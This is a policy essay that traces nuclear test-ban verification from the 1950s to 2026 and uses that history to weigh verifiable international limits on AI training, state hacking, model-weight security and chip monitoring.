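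Even a compromise at five or six inspections might not have produced a treaty. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate, and too few senators would probably have supported a complete ban with any number of inspections that the Soviet Union would accept. Verification also looked like a bigger problem than it was, because the inspections were meant to deal with earthquakes that seismologists would soon be able to identify from a distance.

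In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Fallout was the public's main worry, and each side could detect these tests with its own instruments. The treaty has no inspectors or procedure for checking compliance. To win the American military's support, Kennedy promised a large programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

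The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed weapons development. France and China refused to sign because they still wanted to test in the atmosphere. But the dispute transformed seismology. American national funding for the field had been about $0.7 million a year, and the 1959 panel got it raised to more than 20 times that amount. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had wanted in 1963, without the network that the experts had designed.

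### The 150-kiloton limit and the measurements of 1988

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The ban limited only the largest new warheads. Seismometers could detect far smaller explosions, but it was difficult to measure yields accurately enough to know whether a test had exceeded the limit.

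The treaty then stalled in the Senate amid arguments about Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. Geology explains much of the suspicion. Under the formula for Kazakhstan, a test at the 150-kiloton limit has a magnitude of about 6.1. Under the Nevada formula, the same magnitude implies a yield of about 470 kilotons, about three times the limit. American analysts corrected for the difference in rock, but for years their correction was too small.

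The two sides eventually settled the question by measuring each other's explosions at close range. In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada for an American test, and in September American scientists went to Kazakhstan for a Soviet one. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield. Seismologists could then use the known yield to check their formula for the other side's test site.

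In 1990 the two governments added rules that allowed such measurements at large tests, and the Senate approved the treaty. Better measurement was only part of the reason, because good relations between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the visits possible. But the visits removed a source of false accusations that goodwill alone could not have removed.

### The ban of 1996 and its network

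Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994 and made serious progress after states extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, recalls that France and China strained the talks by announcing that they needed a few more tests first. The conference required unanimity, but India objected, and the talks ended in August 1996 without it. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority that September.

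The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five original nuclear powers understand this to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Under this reading, they can still run "subcritical" experiments, which compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting one.

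The treaty also resolved the old dispute over inspections, at least on paper. It sets no quota and gives no state a veto. A member can request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and the inspection goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council agree.

None of this can happen until the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly over doubts about verification. Russia became the ninth in November 2023, when Vladimir Putin withdrew its ratification to match the American position. Russia remains a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный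 временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country had recently ratified the treaty and that Russia blames the United States for the deadlock.

The monitoring network works anyway. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities by February 2026. The full network will have 170 seismic stations, 60 stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles or gases, and 16 laboratories. Fifty of the seismic stations send data continuously. The others send it when analysts ask for more data on an event.

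The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to a CTBTO statement (2026). The first, in October 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1 and probably a yield below 1 kiloton, and 22 stations recorded it although the network was far from complete. Seismometer readings alone cannot distinguish a nuclear blast from a chemical one of the same size, but about two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of the rock after a nuclear explosion. The gas does not always escape, and the network found none after the second test in 2009. The sixth test, in September 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1.

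### The dispute over testing since 2025

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests, and that later statements by senior officials left unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions. The energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless told officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations.

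Experts told Losey (2025) that renewed American tests would backfire because other countries would test too and catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so Chinese designers probably have more to learn from another test than American ones do.

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. An American official said that instruments had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event nearby, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from the Japanese research institute JIIA. ThePrint reported that he also said China had muffled the explosion in a large underground chamber. China denied the accusation. In an interview published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna said the monitoring network had detected nothing consistent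 with a nuclear test.

That is true, but the network probably would not recognise a test this small. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) said its stations had recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500 tonnes at which it can reliably identify a nuclear explosion, so it could not determine the cause.

The argument is hard to settle because very different events could have produced the same signal. The Kazakh formula gives a yield of roughly 5 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75, but it was based on much larger tests elsewhere. If a cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of 70, the yield could have been nearly 400 tonnes. A small earthquake or an ordinary chemical explosion could also have made the signal. The Arms Control Association says that data from other civilian networks are also inconclusive, and that nobody has independently confirmed the American charges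 that China and Russia conducted very small tests.

The United States has tried to improve its own detection of nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study the signals of muffled blasts (NNSA, 2026). But an American method that depends partly on secret data is unlikely to persuade China or countries that doubt the accusation.

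Visits to the test sites would help more. In October CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had begun to discuss visiting each other's nuclear facilities, an idea China had reportedly raised first. Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) adds that the United States was willing to discuss visits to test sites. According to Feshchuk's *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты* (2026), China's foreign ministry then denied having discussed such visits.

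By mid-November 2026 no country had openly resumed nuclear explosions. Russia's envoy in Vienna said Moscow was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States tested, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026). Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, warned of a "domino effect", according to Sputnik's *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应* (2026). Apart from North Korea, no state is known for certain to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998. The treaty has probably helped, even though it is not in force, but so has the ability of the most experienced states to maintain their warheads without testing.

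### Could AI training be limited in the same way?

The historian Niall Ferguson sees a parallel between the early nuclear arms race and the AI race between the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he argues for a new détente based on AI arms control. A test ban would be an attractive model because it limits something that developers must do to make progress and that outsiders can detect.

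A large training run, which can take weeks or months, is the closest equivalent to a nuclear test. Satellite images can show the data centre and the power lines that supply it.

Other countries can't easily see what a data centre is doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so a treaty would need a way to tell the two apart, as seismologists learned to do with explosions and earthquakes. Power use may offer some clues, because training makes many chips work in step, which can cause recognisable swings. But operators already smooth out these swings to protect the electricity grid, so hiding them would take much less effort than digging a secret cavity to muffle a nuclear test. Training also sends no signal through the ground to other countries. Inspectors would probably need access to the data centre or its equipment, and disagreement over access kept underground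 tests out of the 1963 treaty.

A limit on the size of training runs would also weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful today as it was in 1974. Developers could also put more effort into improving models after the main training run, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. A limit would not affect models that already exist, just as a test ban leaves existing warheads usable.

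A limit on AI training would also require governments to give up more than the test bans did. Nuclear tests have little civilian value, so governments gave up hardly anything except weapons development. Training runs produce commercial products and tools for defending networks, along with the ability to hack. A pause would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. American advisers saw this as a reason to stop nuclear testing in 1958, and China could see it as a reason to refuse a limit on training now.

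Tests of what a finished AI model can do are a poor target for a ban. A weapon designer who cannot test a warhead cannot be sure it works. But an AI developer who skips the tests still has a model that can hack, and knows less about how dangerous it is. These tests also take few resources and are easy to hide.

The measurements of 1988 are a better precedent for them. American and Chinese experts could each test the same open-weight model and compare their results, which would show whether their methods agree. Each government could then more easily interpret the results that the other reports for its own closed models. The precedent has limits, because a bomb's yield is a physical quantity, while a model's score depends on how hard the testers try to get good results from it. A government could therefore hide a dangerous model by testing it badly. The testers would also have to choose tasks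 that don't reveal hacking methods their own side wants to keep secret.

Research on how to monitor AI training can begin before there is a treaty. The United States began funding better seismology around 1960, when the test ban negotiations were going badly, and the results were ready long before governments wanted a complete ban.

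## What the cases share, and which binding rules could be checked

Since 1963, rival states have agreed to limit many kinds of behaviour, and the agreements differ in how anyone would notice a breach. Some restrict an object, such as plutonium, some restrict an act, such as a test explosion, and some protect a target, such as a water system.

| Agreement | What it limits | How others notice a breach | What a state gives up | Known breaches | Result |
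|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Act: nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own instruments | Little, since tests could move underground | Debris from some underground tests crossed borders | Much less fallout, but testing continued |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Object: nuclear weapons | Inspectors measure nuclear material | The bomb, except for the five states that had it | Iraq, Libya, North Korea, and Iran's breach of safeguards | Nine nuclear states today |
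| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Object: germs and toxins with no peaceful purpose | Mostly through accidents and defectors | For the United States, a weapon it hardly needed | The Soviet programme | No known use in war |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Act: dangerous manoeuvres | Crews see them | Harassment at close range | Soviet ships bumped two American ones in 1988 | Fewer dangerous encounters |
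| Threshold test ban, 1974 | Act: tests above 150 kilotons | Distant seismometers, later also measurements on site | The largest new warheads | None proved | Smaller tests continued |
| Full test ban, 1996, not in force | Act: all nuclear explosions | A worldwide network | New warheads that need testing | None proved against a signatory | Tests almost ended |
| US–China pledge, 2015 | Act: hacking to steal business secrets | Security companies and spies count break-ins | Theft that neither side admitted to | American prosecutors alleged thefts until 2018 | Fewer break-ins for a year or two, partly for other reasons |
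| UN infrastructure norm, 2015 | Target: critical infrastructure | Services stop, and investigators look for the culprit | Sabotage in peacetime | The Ukrainian blackouts, which Russia denies causing | Sabotage is rare, mostly for other reasons |

### Patterns and exceptions

Limits on acts that a rival can observe for itself have held best. The main examples are the test bans and the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The Ukrainian blackouts were also easy to observe, but they happened again a year later. A nuclear test in Kazakhstan was obviously Soviet, whereas a blackout doesn't show who caused it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works fairly well even though it limits possession, which is usually hard to check, because inspectors can measure plutonium.

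States have also tended to give up things they valued little. The Soviet Union valued biological weapons highly and signed the Convention anyway, but a government that expects no inspectors loses little by signing. South Korea gave up a weapon it probably wanted, but only under heavy American pressure.

It is less clear how much rivals need to trust each other. Wan and colleagues analysed their 128 agreements in a two-day research exercise and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. The 1988 test-site visits are consistent with this, since they followed a thaw between Washington and Moscow. But the superpowers distrusted each other when they signed the treaties of 1963 and 1968. The 1963 treaty relied on each side's own instruments, and inspections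 under the 1968 treaty mostly took place in third countries. An agreement that requires little access therefore has a better chance today than one that requires a lot.

Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that past arms control succeeded only between equals, and that Washington now wants a two-year lead in AI before it talks to Beijing. Rough equality did help the superpowers agree. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds more than 180 countries to forgo the nuclear weapons that five others have, and the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking came after the United States threatened China with sanctions.

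### When a promise is worth keeping

A simple inequality shows how cheaper attacks could undo a promise that used to hold. Suppose a state has promised not to carry out some kind of attack but could do it secretly. Let s be the chance that the attack succeeds, G the gain if it does, and C the cost of carrying it out. Let p be the chance that others attribute the attack to the state, and L the penalty it then suffers. The state keeps its promise when

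pL > sG − C

The left side is the expected penalty and the right side is the expected net gain. The numbers below are invented, starting with G = 10, s = 1, C = 6, p = 0.3 and L = 15.

| Situation | Net gain (sG − C) | Expected penalty (pL) | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks are expensive | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 | Complies |
| AI cuts the cost to 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 4.5 | Cheats |
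| Cost stays at 1, but attribution improves to 0.65 | 9 | 0.65 × 15 = 9.75 | Complies |
| Cost stays at 1, attribution stays at 0.3, but better defence halves the chance of success | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4.5 | Complies |
| Same defence, but AI lowers the chance of attribution to 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 × 15 = 3 | Cheats |

With the cheaper attack, the chance of attribution would have to rise from 0.3 to above 0.6, or the penalty more than double, before the state complies again. Neither is likely to happen quickly. Charges over the Ukrainian blackouts took years, and AI may make attribution harder. A government can improve its defences without a rival's agreement, but the last row shows that this may not be enough if attribution gets worse at the same time.

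The inequality treats a state as a single decision-maker, although its diplomats and its spies may disagree. It leaves out accidents, false accusations, the risk that retaliation leads to war, and any reluctance to harm civilians. It also leaves out the possibility that a state cheats because it believes its rival is already cheating, as many Soviet officials believed about American biological weapons. A state that benefits from an agreement may also comply to preserve it, although one could count the loss of the agreement as part of the penalty. The numbers therefore can't predict what any government will do, but they do show why a promise can fail without anyone's intentions changing.

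### The case for and against a cyber treaty

Critics of cyber arms control usually begin with definitions. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a review of the debate by a Washington think tank, explains that much software becomes a weapon only when somebody uses it in a certain way. Verification would require measuring a state's arsenal at the start and then monitoring it, and secrecy makes both difficult. Enforcement also depends on attribution. Other critics point out that treaties are slow to negotiate. The Law of the Sea took more than a decade, while hacking techniques change every few months.

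Supporters reply that a treaty could regulate conduct rather than technology, which the Stimson Center also recommends. A ban on attacking hospitals doesn't require a definition of a cyber weapon, and it wouldn't go out of date quickly. The bans on poison in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 outlasted the weapons of their time. Investigators would begin only after an attack, and given enough time they can often identify who was responsible for a large one.

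Some supporters also want a joint body, modelled on the network that detects nuclear tests, to investigate major attacks. It would help countries that can't afford their own investigators, and its findings might convince governments that doubt American intelligence. The Stimson Center describes a similar proposal, for a consortium of non-governmental experts, that has attracted little political support.

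The comparison with nuclear tests is weaker than it looks, because the evidence of a hack is on the victim's computers and in the secret files of intelligence agencies. A joint body would depend on what victims and agencies chose to hand over. It could still make attribution more likely when the victim cooperates, particularly for a small country that nobody would otherwise believe.

The UN's consensus rule is a separate obstacle, and governments have got around it before. Wan and colleagues recommend the method that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones. The states that wanted a ban agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups, and 111 states signed. The UN General Assembly also adopted the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 by a vote after a few states had blocked consensus.

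The drawback is that major powers may stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the cluster munitions ban. Both Russia and Ukraine have used these weapons in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the ban still makes using them more damaging to a country's reputation. A hacking treaty without the main hacking powers might have the same modest effect, but it would protect its members' power grids from few of the attackers who threaten them.

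### Why a state can't show its exploits to an inspector

An exploit, unlike a missile, may stop working after it is inspected, because anyone who sees how it works can tell the software's maker, who will then fix the flaw. Inspectors could also copy the exploit. According to the Stimson Center, inspections could reveal gaps in the inspected state's defences as well.

Even a partial disclosure could expose a state's exploits. If a state told inspectors only that it had two exploits for a certain router, the other side could direct an AI model to search that router's code and might find both flaws within days. As searching gets cheaper, smaller hints become enough to ruin an exploit.

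Cryptography offers a partial solution. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that researchers had used such proofs to show that they had a working exploit without revealing how it worked. This would let a state prove that it has an exploit, but arms control usually requires proof that a state does not have something. If a treaty limited each side to ten exploits, no known method could show that a state did not have an eleventh.

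A state can verifiably give up a single exploit by reporting the flaw so that the maker fixes it, but it can't show that it has reported every flaw it knows. It would have the same difficulty proving that it had ended its pre-positioning in a rival's power grid. It would have to name the networks it had been in and explain how it got in, and the rival would use that information to keep it out for good.

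Limits on what states possess are therefore poor candidates for a binding rule. The proposals below instead restrict attacks on particular targets, or deal with software companies, AI developers and data centres, which are easier to observe than exploits.

### Targets that states might agree to spare

Nuclear command systems are a strong candidate for protection because an intrusion could start a war by mistake. A government that discovered an intrusion during a crisis might use its weapons first for fear of losing the ability to retaliate, even if the intruder was only spying. A useful rule would therefore have to ban all intrusions, including those for espionage.

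Each side would have to check such a rule by searching its own networks, and a skilled intruder might stay hidden for years. If a search did find an intrusion, there would be few suspects. The United States would probably object that some satellites and radio links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and that it wants to be able to disrupt these systems in a conventional war. The New York Times reported in 2017 that it had also used hacking to sabotage North Korean missile tests. Russia and China have similar reasons to resist a broad ban. A ban limited to systems that each side has named as purely nuclear would be more acceptable, although rivals could use the list to find targets.

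A rule against attacking hospitals is an easier case, because governments gain very little from such attacks and the law of armed conflict already protects hospitals in war. The hard part of checking compliance is identifying the attacker. Few governments would openly refuse the rule, but Russia would probably resist a duty to stop criminals on its territory, who cause much of the harm to hospitals. Król proposes forcing any state whose internet addresses appear in a lethal attack to cooperate with the investigation, and perhaps cutting it off from the global internet if it refuses. Disconnection would be a severe penalty for a country whose computers someone else may have hijacked, and cutting off a whole population would harm its hospitals too.

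Banks depend on each other across borders, so a state that corrupts another's financial records may damage its own economy. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed that the G20 countries promise not to tamper with financial institutions' data, though they could still spy on banks. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a similar argument that a cyberattack which shut down much of China's manufacturing would hurt the whole world roughly as the COVID pandemic did.

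Countries with less to lose from attacks on banks would refuse a rule against them. American prosecutors blame North Korea for stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and a country under heavy sanctions has little stake in the banking system. War also changes the incentives. In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were fighting, a group widely linked to Israel said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. A rule on banks could probably hold between the United States and China in peacetime, when both would suffer from a breach, but it is less likely to hold for countries that are at war or outside the banking system.

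### A duty to report flaws

A treaty could require governments to report the software flaws they find instead of keeping them for spying. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, strengthened the argument for this. The attackers used an exploit that the NSA had kept secret for years before somebody stole and published it.

The United States already has an internal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, and it published the rules that year. Officials can keep a flaw secret if they judge it valuable enough. Outsiders couldn't check whether a government was meeting a stricter duty to disclose, because they can't see the flaws it doesn't report. A breach would come to light only if an investigator caught a government using a flaw it should have disclosed. Król notes that intelligence agencies have little incentive to disclose the flaws they collect, and every country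 with a serious agency would probably refuse such a duty.

A duty on companies is more realistic. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A regulator can check compliance by comparing the warning with the company's emails, its patches and the victims' accounts. But foreign governments may worry about who else reads the reports, as they do about China's similar law. Sending reports to the software's maker first, and to governments only once a fix is ready, would reduce that worry. It would also leave intelligence agencies fewer unfixed flaws to exploit, so some governments would dislike the proposal.

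### Securing model weights and reporting incidents

If a spy steals the weights of a strong AI model, the developer's safeguards no longer matter. A binding rule could require developers to protect their weights to a set standard. In 2024 the research institute RAND described five levels of security for model weights. The highest is meant to resist the most determined operations by the most capable states.

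Each government already wants its own companies to protect their AI models from theft, so it has little reason to cheat on a rule requiring them to do so. Showing compliance to a rival is difficult because a detailed security audit would also help thieves, so foreign governments would probably see only a certificate. That may be enough, because a country benefits from protecting its own models even if its rival doesn't. An international rule would matter most for countries that host another country's models in their data centres.

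The rule would be much more controversial if it also stopped companies from publishing weights, because China's leading developers and the many countries that rely on their models would object. But a rule that punished a company for leaking weights and still allowed it to publish them would do little to keep strong models from attackers.

The other half of this proposal is a duty to report incidents, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, call for mandatory reporting of AI breaches, vulnerabilities and hostile uses. They argue that current policy relies too much on predicting what models might do, and that records of actual misuse would show where the danger is. They also suggest that new rules should expire or face compulsory review, because the technology changes quickly.

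Incident reporting is easier to check than most rules in this field. An intrusion leaves evidence with the victim as well as the company, so a company that doesn't report it risks exposure later. Both may miss an intrusion, but regulators could make this less likely by requiring companies to keep records of what their AI agents do and by inspecting samples of them.

The American government has so far preferred company promises to binding rules. On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may still help, because companies that have set up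 audits could comply more cheaply with a law requiring them.

### Monitoring chips and training

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes what a US–China agreement on AI training might look like. Each country would promise not to carry out any training run above a certain amount of computing unless the run was declared in advance and monitored. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the owners of large data centres to keep records that they couldn't secretly alter. A secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for a visit if they didn't match. Special chips might eventually prove how much computing they had done without revealing what they had computed.

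The agreement would give each side warning but wouldn't cap anything. This could help somewhat against hacking, because a government that knew its rival would soon have a much stronger model could hurry to patch its most important systems. But the agreement would reveal nothing about attacks that use existing models, and smuggled chips wouldn't appear on the lists.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that states can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Daley warns that solving one verification problem can make another worse. With better AI tools, inspectors would find more cheating in the records, but they could also infer more of a company's secrets. Hiding more of the data protects those secrets but leaves more doubt, which opponents at home can use to demand more inspections.

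Daley finds a precedent in the dispute over nuclear test inspections. The number of inspections each side proposed was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not a seismologist's calculation. Better instruments alone would not have settled the dispute.

The country most likely to refuse is one that expects to win. Both sides gain from knowing what the other is doing if a lead in AI would be temporary, but Daley points out that the leader has no reason to give warning if its lead could become permanent. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That is plausible if both believe that a race endangers the winner too, but many American officials still talk about AI as a race to win.

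### Slowing development by law

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the United States to slow its own AI companies down. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI capabilities were improving too fast for work on preventing risks to keep up. In November, he outlined possible legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, disclose serious incidents, and give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. The government could block training or release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Companies could not use a much stronger model to help develop its successors for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days.

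Regulators could check much of this, because evaluators inside a company can see far more than a foreign inspector could. But a Chinese official would have to trust the American evaluators, who might be reluctant to embarrass their own government.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much such measures would delay AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. If the 60 to 90 day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

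A few extra months would help defenders, but the waiting period applies only to developing new models. Unless the law said otherwise, an intelligence agency could use the new model for hacking on the first day.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to deal with China. Amodei considers a pause in AI research infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Lifland thinks the United States should pause now to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown by both countries. A pause would test whether China wants a deal, but the United States would lose part of its lead if China didn't respond.

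Either plan needs willing governments. A few days after Xi's September visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Yet the two leaders had just agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. China might also refuse while American chip controls remain in place.

### Threatening a rival into a deal

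Some strategists would rely on threats. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain decisive superiority through AI, rivals might sabotage its project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, with physical attacks on its data centres. Fear of sabotage might make all sides prefer negotiated limits.

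This raises the penalty L in the inequality. Threats have sometimes led to agreements, and the sanctions the United States was preparing in September 2015 probably helped produce the pledge on commercial hacking. But those sanctions would have punished a few companies, while bombing a data centre in China could start a war between nuclear powers. A rival might not believe the threat, or might believe it and strike first.

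Attacks can also lead a state to hide its programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put much more effort into the secret enrichment programme that inspectors discovered ten years later. AI developers could respond to threats by spreading their training over many sites or hiding it, which would make later verification harder.

The proposal is close to self-defeating as a way to restrain state hacking. To be able to carry out the threat, each side would have to pre-position, breaking into the other's most important data centres in peacetime and staying there. That would give both governments another reason to keep the exploits that a treaty would try to limit.

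### Do treaties reward cheats?

The strongest opponents of arms control think it puts countries that comply at a disadvantage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts and agencies would enforce an AI treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China ignored it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about and did not punish, and with Soviet cheating in the Cold War. A treaty can also stop the honest side from learning about a weapon that the cheating side continues to study. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips and manufacturing tools, and develop AI as quickly as possible.

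The Soviet biological programme shows that this danger is real. Dodge and Hochberg are also right that a country can't inspect what a general-purpose model is for, since the same model may write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

Their own proposal has a similar problem. They say inspectors could not measure computing power, but they also want strict controls on chips and cloud services, including chips that buyers already have. To enforce those controls, officials would have to find out where the chips are and who is using them, which is much of what a treaty on training would require. Denying China new chips also would not stop Chinese hackers from using the models they already have.

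Their account of American behaviour is too flattering. Domestic law makes it harder for the United States to cheat secretly, but it doesn't prevent the government from withdrawing from an agreement. A Chinese negotiator could cite the American exit from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to argue that it is the Americans whose promises don't last.

Supporters of treaties add that a state that breaks a treaty would probably have done the same thing without one. A clear prohibition at least makes a breach easier to recognise and harder to explain away, and it allows the victim to take countermeasures. These benefits depend on somebody detecting the breach and being willing to act. Germany's neighbours knew that it was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, but they were unwilling to act.

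The harm that cheating can do depends on what the honest side has given up. If the United States and Russia both promised not to attack hospitals and Russia broke its promise, American hospitals would be no more exposed than they are now, and the United States would have lost an option it hardly wanted. The United States would lose much more if it gave up its access to China's power grid while China secretly kept its access to the American one.
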